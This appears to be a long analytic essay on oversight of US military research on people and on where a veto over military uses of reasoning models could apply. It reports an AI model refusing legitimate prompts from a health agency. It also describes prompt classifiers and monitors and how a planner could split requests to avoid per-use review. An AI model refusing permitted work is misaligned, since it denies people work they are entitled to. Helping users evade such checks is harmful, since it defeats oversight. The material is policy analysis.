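Congress later took away the FDA commissioner's power to waive consent. Under 10 USC 1107, which it passed in 1997 and amended the next year, the Pentagon must tell service members when it gives them an investigational drug. Only the president may waive the drug law's consent requirement for troops in a particular military operation. The waiver must be in writing and may be based on national security interests.

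President Clinton's Executive Order 13139, of September 1999, set out the procedure. The defence secretary must make the request personally, the FDA reviews it, and the president decides. The FDA (1999) had already asked the public whether it should revoke or amend its 1990 rule, and in October 1999 it replaced the rule. The new rule requires the IRB that reviews a request to include at least three members who are not federal employees or officers, apart from their service on the board, a requirement that a board made up like the Army's of October 1990 would not meet.

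These changes make a waiver harder to get and make clear who is responsible for it. The outside members could also ask the questions missing from the 1990 minutes. But the final decision has moved from a civilian regulator to the president, who as commander-in-chief heads the organisation that wants to use the drug. Whether an elected official should have the final say on such matters is a separate question.

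*White House Sets Rules for Use of Investigational Drugs* (1999), a Pentagon news story, reported that defence leaders stood by the earlier decision to use pyridostigmine, even though a new literature review had not ruled it out as a cause of veterans' illnesses.

### Operations that are "not research"

The current Common Rule contains a general version of the argument that Sisson made to the Army board. Section 46.102(l)(4), added in 2018, excludes from the definition of research "authorized operational activities (as determined by each agency)" that support intelligence, homeland security, defence or other national security missions.

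In 1990 the Pentagon had to argue that using two particular products in one operation was treatment rather than research. Its lawyers wrote a memo, the board heard the argument, and a judge examined it. Under the 2018 clause, an agency can classify a whole type of activity as operational without showing that it falls outside the ordinary definition of research. Department heads are still bound by the Belmont principles, but they judge their own department's work, and the clause provides no outside check on the classification.

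There are sensible reasons for such a clause. An army that studies why its last patrol failed and an intelligence agency that compares its sources are both investigating systematically, but few people would want an IRB to approve that work. The clause may also have done little more than record what agencies already assumed. It causes difficulty when an activity is both an operation and an experiment.

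Suppose an intelligence unit gives 200 analysts a reasoning model during a real operation. Half see the steps behind its answers, half see only the answers, and the unit records which group catches more errors. If a university ran this comparison with Pentagon money, it would probably count as human-subjects research, though it might be exempt from full review. If the Pentagon authorised the comparison as part of the operation, the Pentagon could classify it as an operational activity, and the Common Rule would then not require IRB review. The Pentagon's standing review boards handle what the Pentagon classifies as research, so it makes that decision before any board is involved.

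The clause changes only the Common Rule, so the Pentagon still could not repeat the Gulf War waivers on its own. An investigational drug would still need the FDA's involvement, and the president would still have to sign any waiver of consent. Neither requirement applies to a reasoning model, because it is not a drug.

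## Secret research and boards inside the defence department

The Pentagon needed the FDA's help in the Gulf War because it was giving troops unapproved drugs. Much of its research on people doesn't involve unapproved drugs, so the same department can pay for a study, enforce the rules that govern it and use the results. Secrecy removes another check, because outsiders don't know about the study and so can't object to it.

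### The Cincinnati radiation study

In 1960 Eugene Saenger, a radiologist at the University of Cincinnati, began a study in which patients with advanced cancer received whole-body radiation. The Pentagon helped pay for it until 1972. According to the Department of Defense, the military wanted to predict how many soldiers would need hospital care on a nuclear battlefield and how much work the others could still do. It also wanted a simple test, perhaps of body fluids, to show how large a dose a person had received. The Pentagon counts 88 patients. O'Connor (2010), in *Historian revisits a battlefield of Cold War medicine*, puts the number at about 90, most of them Black.

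The medical case for the treatment was weak. Doctors had accepted whole-body radiation for leukaemia and lymphoma by the 1940s, but cancers of the breast, lung and colon resisted it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *What is TBI?*, part of its 1995 report, explains that the doses needed to shrink such tumours could kill the patient unless doctors also supported the bone marrow. Even about 125 rad damages the marrow moderately, which can lead to bleeding and infection. New radiation machines gave researchers a reason to try again in the 1950s, but by the late 1960s chemotherapy looked more effective and their interest was fading, although the Pentagon's reason for wanting the data had not changed.

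Cincinnati was one of five such projects between 1950 and 1972. The Pentagon says its role in them was to pay for collecting and analysing data after treatment, which implies that the doctors chose the radiation and the military only observed. The four organisations that reviewed and approved the proposal at Baylor University in Texas in 1952 were all defence bodies.

Documents released later show that, from 1966, some faculty at the University of Cincinnati worried about the amount of radiation and about how Saenger was informing his patients. The researchers did not tell patients about the military's involvement until outsiders began asking questions. The faculty's concerns did not stop the work, and in October 1971 Saenger, Silberstein and colleagues reported to the Pentagon in *Radiation Effects in Man* that the university's committee had approved the studies.

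The doubters had few rules or precedents to rely on. Review by local committees was new, and the NIH had only recently begun to require it for NIH-funded research. The Cincinnati contract was with the Pentagon, which had issued its own policy on human subjects in 1964 and wanted the results.

Publicity ended the study. Martha Stephens, who taught English at the university, read a short article about it in the *Village Voice* in October 1971, pressed the university for information and made her findings public. The Pentagon offered to renew the contract for another term, but the university refused. The refusal that stopped the experiments therefore came from the institution that held the contract, five years after its faculty had first raised concerns. The patients' families later sued, and the case was settled in 1999 for $3.6 million, according to The Washington Times (2007).

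The advisory committee, which President Clinton had set up in 1994, was badly split over Saenger. The historian Gerald Kutcher told O'Connor that he was more interested in why colleagues accepted Saenger than in judging him. In Kutcher's account, the committee could not distinguish Saenger's practices from those of his peers. A review board of those peers might have had the same difficulty, regardless of who funded the research.

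### The 1997 memorandum on classified research

The advisory committee made more definite proposals on secret research. It accepted that the government might sometimes need classified studies on people, but thought they should be a "rare event". It wanted each study to be approved by an independent panel made up entirely of experts and citizens from outside government, all with security clearances.

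The administration accepted most of the committee's recommendations on classified research but not its proposed panel. The Human Radiation Interagency Working Group's *Protecting Future Human Subjects* explains that the administration instead kept the ordinary IRB, added one member from outside government, and gave any member a right to appeal. That outsider could be alone among government employees, whereas outsiders would have held every vote on the proposed panel.

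Clinton signed the memorandum on 27 March 1997. The Federal Register's *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997) contains the full text. It directed agencies to propose several changes to the Common Rule for classified studies:

- No board could waive informed consent or use the faster single-reviewer procedure.
- Researchers would have to tell subjects that the project was classified and what that meant.
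- They would also have to name the agency paying for it, unless the risk was minimal and the name could compromise intelligence sources or methods.
- The board's unaffiliated member would have to come from outside government and hold a clearance.
- The board would have to decide whether subjects needed classified information in order to give valid consent.

The memorandum also required the head of an agency to personally approve each classified project. Every year, agencies had to report the number of projects and subjects to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was to publish the totals.

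### One member's right to appeal

Under the Common Rule, a member who loses a vote has no further say. The memorandum would let any member who opposes a classified study appeal the board's approval to the head of the sponsoring agency. If the agency head sides with the board, the member could appeal to the director of OSTP. The director could then approve or disapprove the study, or convene a new board of people with security clearances from outside government to decide.

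The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, includes this right in its own rules. The current version is in its order *Protection of Human Research Subjects*, dated 5 August 2026.

Suppose the air force pays an Energy Department laboratory to run a classified test, with laboratory employees as subjects, of whether a reasoning model can tell from interviews when someone is lying. Six of the review board's seven members vote to approve the study. The seventh, a retired lawyer from outside government, thinks the employees cannot freely refuse because their managers will know who refused.

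She first appeals to the department's institutional official, a senior civil servant responsible for human-subjects research. If she is not satisfied, she can appeal to the energy secretary, and then to either the director of OSTP or the director of national intelligence. Whoever hears the final appeal, or a designee, can stop the study, allow it, or pass it to another board. That board should consist of unaffiliated members with clearances "to the extent possible".

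The right is valuable because a single member can challenge an approval, taking the case to a cabinet secretary and beyond, even if her six colleagues object. The department must also keep the records of the review permanently. The right does not let a researcher or sponsor challenge a refusal.

But the member cannot stop the study herself. Every official who hears her appeal works for the president, and so does any defence secretary who wants the results. At the Energy Department, the official who hears the first appeal also appoints the members of the two central boards and must approve any classified study before it begins. He may be reluctant to find fault with a board he chose. The final appeal used to go only to OSTP, according to an earlier Department of Energy text. It can now also go to the director of national intelligence, who is a less reassuring choice because the intelligence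 agencies may want the research, but the wording seems to let the member choose between the two.

Neither the memorandum nor the order requires a study to wait while an appeal is pending. The institutional official must approve a classified study before it starts, so the lawyer's first appeal would probably delay it. But the air force might have the study's results before she reached the White House. The appeal provisions also do not protect her from losing her seat on the board.

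The grounds for her objection also matter. IRBs normally consider worries like hers about pressure on employees. If she objected instead that the air force would use the model to interrogate prisoners, her colleagues could properly reply that the Common Rule excludes later uses from an IRB's review. The memorandum does not list the grounds on which the OSTP director may disapprove a study, so a sympathetic director could perhaps listen to her, though it would be rash to rely on that.

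This power falls between a binding veto and an ordinary advisory review. A single dissenter can force senior officials to make a decision they might have preferred to leave to a committee, but the government still decides. This is probably the strongest power that American rules give to one reviewer. It would not have helped at Cincinnati, because it covers only classified studies and Saenger's 1971 report to the Pentagon was unclassified.

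### Whether the rules were ever written

The memorandum gave agencies one year to issue final regulations. They appear not to have done so, since the Common Rule as revised in 2018 has no separate provisions on classified research. In 2015 Energy Department lawyers had to determine whether the memorandum still applied to the department, and they concluded that it did, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Rules on Classified Human Subject Research at the Dept of Energy* (2016). The question would hardly have come up if a regulation had replaced the memorandum.

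Read literally, the memorandum prohibits an agency from conducting any classified research on people after March 1998 unless it has put the changes into regulation. Agencies evidently read it differently. The Energy Department listed ten classified studies for the 2017 financial year and eleven for 2018, all rated minimal risk, according to *From Blue Dragon to Woodstock* (2026) by The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records. The site requested the 2018 list in March 2019 and in January 2026 received a single page, which gave code names and numbers of participants but not the purpose of any study. Nobody outside government could easily challenge the agencies' reading, because the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court.

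Most of the Energy Department's classified human studies are for other federal agencies, which pay the full cost. Its version of the appeal therefore has one advantage over the original in the memorandum. Under the memorandum, the first appeal goes to the head of the sponsoring agency, who would be the defence secretary in the lie-detection example. Under the Energy Department's order, it goes to officials of the department doing the work, who do not need the lie detector themselves, though they may want to keep a paying customer.

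No appeal under the memorandum or the Energy Department's rules appears to be publicly known. Members may never have used their right to appeal, or the records may be secret. The annual reports to OSTP cover only the numbers of projects and subjects, so they would not reveal an appeal. As far as anyone outside government can tell, no one has tested whether a lone dissenter can stop a classified study.

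### The Pentagon's second review

The Pentagon's own rules are in Defense Department Instruction 3216.02, which dates from April 2020. The latest public revision, which mainly concerned human embryos, appears to be from June 2022. The Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024) reprints the instruction in full and adds the air force's own requirements.

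When the Pentagon pays a university for research on people, a federal employee called a human research protection official must review the study, even if the university's IRB has approved it. The contract must bar the university from starting until this official agrees. The official can agree, require changes or refuse, according to Michigan State University's *U.S. Department of Defense Requirements*, which describes an earlier version of the air force rules.

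If the air force were paying for the targeting-aid study described earlier, in which 40 soldiers classify vehicles and people in recorded footage, the university would send the official its board's approval, the research plan and the consent forms. The soldiers' command would have to agree to their taking part. If the university thought the study was exempt from full review, it would also have to send the official that decision for checking. The ordinary rules do not require an agency to check a university's exemptions.

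Some studies need a third review, by a service-level office. These include classified studies, most studies in foreign countries and studies that need a waiver of the 1972 consent law. In the air force, the reviewer must be above the institution that did the earlier review or completely separate from it.

The air force rules bar both later reviewers from approving a study that failed its first review, so the later reviews can only add refusals. The official also may not review a study he or she manages. These rules are a safeguard for a university worried about a careless local board.

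But the second reviewer works for the department that wants the research. The review checks whether a study complies with the rules on human subjects, so the official, like an IRB, could not refuse the targeting study over the aid's later use. If a Pentagon board did the original review, its approval also counts as the second review, so no separate official has to look at the study.

### Who can halt a Pentagon study

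The under secretary of defence for research and engineering is in charge of the whole system and also runs much of the Pentagon's work on new military technology. The under secretary holds the powers that the Common Rule gives to the head of a department, including the power to decide what the rule covers and to waive it, and exercises the defence secretary's authority under the 1972 consent law.

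The Pentagon has stronger powers over research on people than an IRB has. Its Office for Human Research Protections, which works at the under secretary's direction, can halt studies, inspect institutions without notice, and limit or withdraw a military service's authority to run such research. If a university breaks the rules, the Pentagon can suspend its award, withhold payment, or contact journals that have published the research.

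The under secretary can also grant exceptions to the instruction if they are lawful and a senior official of the service concerned has justified them in writing. The provision does not require the under secretary to consult anyone outside the department or publish the exception. The under secretary is responsible for developing the Pentagon's technology and also supervises the people who can stop the studies. HHS ended a similar arrangement in 2000, when it moved its enforcement office out of the NIH.

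The office isn't necessarily lenient. Its staff may well care more about the rules than many university administrators do, and a scandal over mistreated soldiers would harm the under secretary's programmes. But there seem to be no public figures on how many studies the office has halted or how many exceptions the under secretary has granted, so we can judge the arrangement only by its structure. Under that structure, a halt that displeased the under secretary would probably not last long.

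### Classified studies at the Pentagon

Section 3.13 of the instruction covers classified research on human subjects. A study is classified if its board or its subjects need classified information, or if the subjects receive or provide such information. A study can belong to a secret programme without being classified itself. After the service has reviewed a classified study, the Office for Human Research Protections must give final approval.

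The section leaves out most of what the 1997 memorandum asked for. The table compares the two with the Energy Department's order.

| | 1997 memorandum | Energy Department order, 2026 | Pentagon instruction, section 3.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver of consent | Prohibited | Only for studies in the exempt categories, after full board review | No special prohibition; general limits apply |
| Telling subjects that the study is classified | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
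| Cleared member from outside government | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| Appeal by a single member | To the agency head, then OSTP | To the institutional official, the secretary, then OSTP or the director of national intelligence | Not mentioned |
| Final approval | The agency head personally | The institutional official, who may brief the secretary first | The Office for Human Research Protections |

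The 1997 memorandum was addressed to the defence secretary as well as the energy secretary, so a member of a Pentagon board could argue that the right of appeal still exists. The Energy Department's lawyers would presumably agree. But the member would have to know about the memorandum and persuade the Pentagon to follow it, whereas a member of an Energy Department board could cite a numbered paragraph in a current order.

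Section 3.13 also repeats that an authorised operational activity is not research on human subjects. The instruction defines such activities more narrowly than the Common Rule does, because it covers only those carried out "solely" in support of the Pentagon's mission. The air force states that research on human subjects is never solely in support of the mission, because it aims to produce generalizable knowledge. On that reading, an air force unit that ran a proper experiment on its analysts would struggle to avoid review by calling it an operation. The other services do not have to follow the air force's interpretation.

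Other exclusions could matter more for AI. The instruction does not treat operational testing, in which troops try out equipment under realistic conditions, as research on human subjects. It also excludes surveys and evaluations that only assess how well a Pentagon programme is working, if the results go only to the officials responsible for it. If the Pentagon gave a reasoning model to several headquarters and measured how much faster they planned, it could probably fit the exercise into one of these categories, and then no board would see it.

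### The air force's rule on AI

The air force added a section on AI to its supplement in January 2024. The section covers any research on people that the air force conducts or supports and that involves AI tools, even research exempt from full board review. It would therefore cover the targeting-aid study, however simple the soldiers' task was.

Researchers must comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and describe how they will meet each one. Under these principles, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020, its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch a system off if it behaves in ways they did not intend. If the study needs a scientific review, the reviewers must consider in writing whether the researchers have applied the principles appropriately. A university must send the paperwork to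 the human research protection official.

This goes beyond what an ordinary IRB examines. If the targeting aid often marked civilian vehicles as military, a reviewer could ask whether it was reliable. Its reliability matters to the people it might be used on as well as to the 40 soldiers. A reviewer who found the answer inadequate could hold up the study for not complying with the supplement.

The rule is still a weak basis for refusing a military use. The principles assume that the Pentagon will build and use AI, and concern how it should do so. A targeting aid that was accurate, well documented and easy to switch off would satisfy them, so they would give someone who objected to any AI in targeting no grounds to refuse it. The air force has also made the written description and review easier to waive than the duty to comply, so a fairly junior commander could waive the documents that show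 whether anyone considered the principles. And the section applies only to research on people, not to operations.

The instruction also allows a wider kind of review. It requires the Office for Human Research Protections to issue guidance on how the services should consider the ethical, legal and social implications of new technologies and controversial research. A committee of the officials who run the services' protection programmes may also act as an ethics panel, which could discuss whether a lie detector or targeting aid should exist at all. However, the instruction describes the committee as advisory, and all its members come from inside the department.

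### The biodefence projects disclosed in 2001

Research without human subjects can avoid all these boards. In September 2001 the *New York Times* disclosed three secret US projects on biological weapons. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy and used it to make harmless microbes. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to test whether the vaccine American troops received protected against it.

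The government described all three projects as defensive. The treaty banning biological weapons allows work with germs for protective purposes, so the projects' legality depended largely on their purpose, much as the Gulf War dispute had depended on whether the purpose was treatment or research. Lawyers and officials inside the government decided whether the projects were legal. Some officials doubted that the treaty allowed anyone to build a germ bomb, even as a test model, but they had no outside body to take their doubts to.

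The anthrax project would probably need review today, because the July 2026 dual-use policy's listed outcomes include weakening a vaccine's protection. The Pentagon could ask for the faster route on national security grounds. Copying a bomblet or building a factory for harmless microbes would probably fall outside the policy, because neither makes a germ more dangerous.

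## What a veto over a reasoning model would apply to

A biomedical reviewer approves or refuses a particular project. The board in the invented sleep study had a protocol, so it knew what it was approving and could tell if the researcher later departed from it. A general-purpose reasoning model has no such protocol, because its developer trains it before most of its uses exist and a military user can give it a new task by typing a sentence.

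Anyone designing a veto over a reasoning model has to decide whether it would apply to the training run that produces the model, a version fine-tuned (trained further) for a military user, the contract, the deployment on a classified network, or each use.

### One model with three jobs

Suppose a military headquarters has a reasoning model on its classified network. Every morning a supply officer asks it to summarise 200 reports on fuel and spare parts. An intelligence analyst gives it 1,000 overnight leads, such as intercepted messages and drone sightings, and asks which to read first. A planning team then gives it the top leads, with recent images, and asks it to propose targets for the next day's strikes.

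All three jobs use the same copy of the model and affect one another. A truck park may end up on the target list because the model ranked a message about it highly. The fuel summary shows which aircraft can reach it. Many, but not all, people who object to the targeting would accept the fuel summaries. In Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, a DeepMind employee argued that even Israel's administrative use of Google's AI made what the employee called genocide cheaper and faster.

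The example is close to what the US military already does. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software that grew out of Project Maven, the programme Google left after its staff protested. The software, now built by the data company Palantir, puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other sources on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target, and an officer can select it, compare the weapons within reach and order a strike from the same screen. Language models let officers ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's model Claude has been used for this. An unnamed official told the author Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

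The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report summarised by The Decoder. The public accounts do not separate Claude's contribution from that of the older image-recognition models. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

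The table compares the five things a reviewer could refuse.

| Object of review | What a reviewer could know | When a refusal still has effect | How the customer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The model's likely abilities, but few of its uses | Before the model is finished | Use an older model or another developer's |
| Fine-tuned version | The customer, the extra training data and the intended job | Before delivery | Adapt a general model with instructions and software |
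| Contract | The permitted uses and the developer's remaining rights | Before signature or at renewal | Sign with a competitor or buy through a contractor |
| Classified deployment | The network, the safeguards and perhaps the users | Before installation; afterwards, mainly for updates | Keep the installed copy or switch supplier |
| Single use | The purpose, the place and the people affected | Until someone acts on the answer | Reword the request or split it up |

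### Refusing to train or adapt the model

A reviewer of a training run could learn that the model will be able to read images or work for hours as an agent. Those abilities are as useful to hospitals as to the military. Refusing to approve the run would prevent the model from being used to propose targets, but it would also prevent fuel summaries and every civilian use, and few companies would accept that.

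The reviewer could instead influence what the model learns to refuse. If the developer trained it to decline requests for targets, the model would keep that behaviour on a network the developer cannot see. But the model could judge only from the text it is given, so it could easily refuse people it should help. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

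Trained refusals also worry the government as a customer. Its lawyers argued in court that a model could contain "red line" restrictions the government didn't know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). A developer that wanted to use such refusals would do better to disclose them, since hidden ones would look like sabotage.

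A fine-tuned version is the closest equivalent to a research protocol, because the developer knows who wants it and roughly what for. Anthropic was the first AI company to supply custom models to national security customers, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). In the example, a reviewer could approve a version trained on supply reports and refuse one trained on past target lists. The reviewer could also object to the removal of safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that it had rejected this wording and that the final contract did not include it.

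A company can refuse a specific project without giving up all military work. Google left a Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware, but still agreed to supply its general models for classified use.

However, the customer may not need a special version. Palantir's tools can give a general model the user's documents, standing instructions and connections to other software. The planning team might therefore get adequate target proposals from the version the reviewer approved for supply reports.

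### The contract and "any lawful use"

Refusing to sign a contract requires no technical enforcement. A reviewer inside the company can read the draft and see which uses it permits, though it may describe them very loosely. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages obtained through a lawsuit, including July 2025 agreements with four AI developers, each worth up to $200 million. The developers were to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. Fuel summaries, ranked leads and target proposals all fit that description, and an IRB would send back a protocol that vague.

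In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, went further in an AI strategy memo issued under the Pentagon's newer name, Department of War (2026). He told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In May the department announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*).

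A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its model. If a customer's contract incorporates the policy, the developer can object when the customer violates it. If the contract instead permits any lawful use without exceptions, the developer can object to a use only on the grounds that it is illegal.

Suppose the company in the example signs such a contract and its ethics board later votes to stop the target proposals. The Pentagon's lawyers consider the strikes lawful, so in their view the headquarters has done nothing the contract forbids. If the company cut off the service, it could be in breach. The vote might bind the company's managers under its own rules, but it would not bind the customer. The board would have a real veto after signing only if the contract excluded target proposals or let the company suspend the service when the board objects. Google's agreement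 reportedly rules out such a veto. It gives the company no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

"Lawful" is also a weak limit where few laws apply. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy does require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change its policies, as critics told Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen its limits. Even if this works as OpenAI intends, it would not give a reviewer grounds to refuse target proposals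 that an officer checks, because the existing rules allow them.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Warren wrote in July that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the May contracts beyond the lawful-use standard. An ethics body outside the companies would need the right to see the contracts before it could review them.

A developer may also supply the military under a contract with another company. Claude reached the Pentagon partly through Palantir, and a veto on only direct sales to the military would not apply to such deals.

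### Once the model is on a classified network

The May agreements cover networks the Pentagon calls Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). A developer can scan requests, suspend an account or change the model on an ordinary commercial service, but on a classified network it can do so only if the arrangement with the Pentagon allows it.

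The best public evidence about what a veto would apply to comes from Anthropic's lawsuits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists among the undisputed facts that Anthropic's usage policy for military work is "a purely contractual limit". The company cannot enforce it technically and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief in a parallel case that it also had no technical means to disable or alter the model once it was in a classified system.

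This ignorance extends to the most serious cases. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab. The Next Web (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know what role Claude had played. He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. An ethics board at Anthropic would have known no more than he did.

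A usage policy still has some value under these conditions. Officers can learn from it what their department has agreed to, and it gives the company grounds to end the contract over a breach, though the company has to rely on someone to report the breach.

Technical safeguards do not depend on a tip-off, and some can act automatically. Besides training the model to refuse, a developer can use classifiers, which are programs that check requests or answers for signs of a forbidden use. Their value depends on who controls them. The government version of Claude has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. OpenAI says it runs and updates its classifiers itself, so it can verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits. If that is right, OpenAI could in principle block the planning team's requests and let the fuel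 summaries through, provided the contract allowed it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, which would leave the government in control of the filter.

OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone. It argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons. Staff at a headquarters with a network connection could still ask a model for a list of targets.

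Company staff with security clearances can see things that a remote reviewer cannot. The Intercept found that an amended contract lets OpenAI engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. An engineer sitting near the planning team might well notice that a tool meant for supply reports was producing target lists. But the engineer is there to help the customer use the system, and could not lawfully describe classified work to an ethics board whose members had no clearances. The company would need cleared reviewers, much as the 1997 memorandum required a cleared outsider on boards reviewing classified studies. The government redacted everything in the contract's "System Oversight" section, which might explain what the engineers can do about a problem.

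Logs work more slowly and cannot stop a strike, but a cleared inspector could use them to find out what the headquarters had asked for and whether its use of the model had changed. Such changes are likely. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that AI tools become normalised as they spread through office software and operational systems. A company that learned from the logs that its logistics tool was now choosing targets could refuse to renew the contract or to provide the next version.

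Withholding a new version would put some pressure on the Pentagon, because Hegseth's memo calls for the latest models on its systems within 30 days of public release. But the headquarters would keep the copy it already had. The developer also could not impose new limits through an update on its own, since an Anthropic executive has testified that updates need approval from the government and the cloud provider, according to AI News (2026).

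The customer could also switch to another supplier. This was hard in early 2026, when the Pentagon relied on one company for language models on its classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that connecting other companies' models took a lot of work and that the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model. By the end of August, the Pentagon's general AI portal offered ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as well as Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A refusal by one developer is now more likely to delay a military use than to end it.

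A review inside the Pentagon could cover every supplier, but it would need to be required by statute. The January memo gives Michael's office a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could waive a deployment review that existed only as department policy.

### Refusing a single use

A reviewer who judged each use separately would have the most information. When the planning team asks about a particular building, the request has a purpose, a place and a date, as a research protocol does. The reviewer could stop that request without affecting the fuel summaries or the rest of the target list.

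The number of targets is a problem, though perhaps not the decisive one. After three weeks, the US campaign in Iran had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS figure cited by Al-Monitor (2026). At ten minutes each, checking them would take 50 to 83 hours a day, a full day's work for about six to ten people. An army could find that many people, but they would need access to the intelligence behind each target and would be doing much the same job as the officers who already approve strikes. They would also offset part of the saving in staff that makes Maven attractive. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war team of more than 2,000.

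If the veto covered every request and not only strikes, people could not check them all. The Pentagon's general AI portal handled tens of millions of prompts in its first five months. Software would have to choose which requests a reviewer saw, and a planner could avoid review by splitting a task into requests that don't mention an attack. For example, the planner might ask the model to list the vehicles near a bridge, then to rank them by military value, and then choose the weapons without its help.

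AI companies have not asked for a veto over particular military operations. Amodei wrote in February that Anthropic had never objected to one. The two limits Anthropic insisted on concern types of use, namely mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A rule about types of use is easier to write into a contract and to check against logs. It also spares engineers from judging strikes on targets they know nothing about.

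### Models that anyone can download

All of these refusals depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Some developers publish the weights, in which case the headquarters in the example could download the model, train it on past target lists and use it for all three jobs without a contract or any communication with the developer.

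If the developer published the weights under a licence that forbids military use, it could not see a breach on a classified network, and could only go to court if it found out about one. Refusals trained into the model also offer little protection, because anyone who holds the weights can try to train them away. A reviewer therefore has to act before release. The H5N1 papers posed the same problem, since nobody could take back the methods after the journals had printed them.

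A developer may have almost as little day-to-day control over a closed model on a classified network as over a model it has published. But the developer of a closed model can still refuse to renew the Pentagon's contract, send engineers or supply the next version. A developer that publishes each new version cannot withhold it from one customer.

According to DW, the startup Reflection, one of the eight companies in the May agreements, makes open-source AI. Warren noted in July, however, that the company had not yet publicly released a model. If it publishes one, its staff could still refuse to help the Pentagon install or adapt it, but the Pentagon could hire someone else to do that.

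Open-weight models also weaken a veto at companies that keep their weights private. If all of those companies refused to let their models propose targets, a military headquarters could use an open-weight model instead, provided it was good enough at interpreting intelligence and the Pentagon had the engineers to run it.

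## What happened when AI companies and their staff refused military terms

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, its competitors accepted them, so the Pentagon did not have to resort to open-weight models. Google's staff had more success in 2018, when their protest led the company to give up a Pentagon contract, but the project continued without Google. The table lists the main refusals since then.

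| What they refused | Who refused | Cost to those who refused | Effect on the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Thousands of Google staff, then management | Several resignations and the contract | Other companies carried on the work |
| A drone-swarm challenge, 2026 | Google's management | A place in a $100 million programme | Unclear |
| Google's classified agreement, 2026 | Some staff, but not management | At least one engineer later resigned | The Pentagon got Gemini |
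| "All lawful uses" of Claude, 2026 | Anthropic's management | Exclusion from Pentagon work | Other developers replaced Anthropic |

### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In a 2018 letter, Google employees wrote, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war" (quoted in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Business Law Today, 2026). Google was then building Maven to detect and track vehicles and other objects in footage from US drones. The employees asked the company to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

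Google gave up the contract, but its new policy was narrower than the one its staff wanted. Its pledge covered only weapons and surveillance that violates international norms, so it could still sell logistics tools or office software to the military. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, and Nolan says it did so without publicity. Google's managers could withdraw the pledge because they had made it themselves, whereas a university's managers cannot repeal the Common Rule to get around their IRB.

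The employees who protested Maven had written about what Google should do, and on this contract Google did what they asked. Their protest failed only if its purpose was to stop Maven, which Palantir now builds for the military. A veto can keep a company out of a project much more easily than it can prevent the military use altogether.

### Google's classified agreement

On 28 April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. More than 560 Google employees had published a protest letter hours earlier, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The letter later passed 600 signatures, still far fewer than in 2018.

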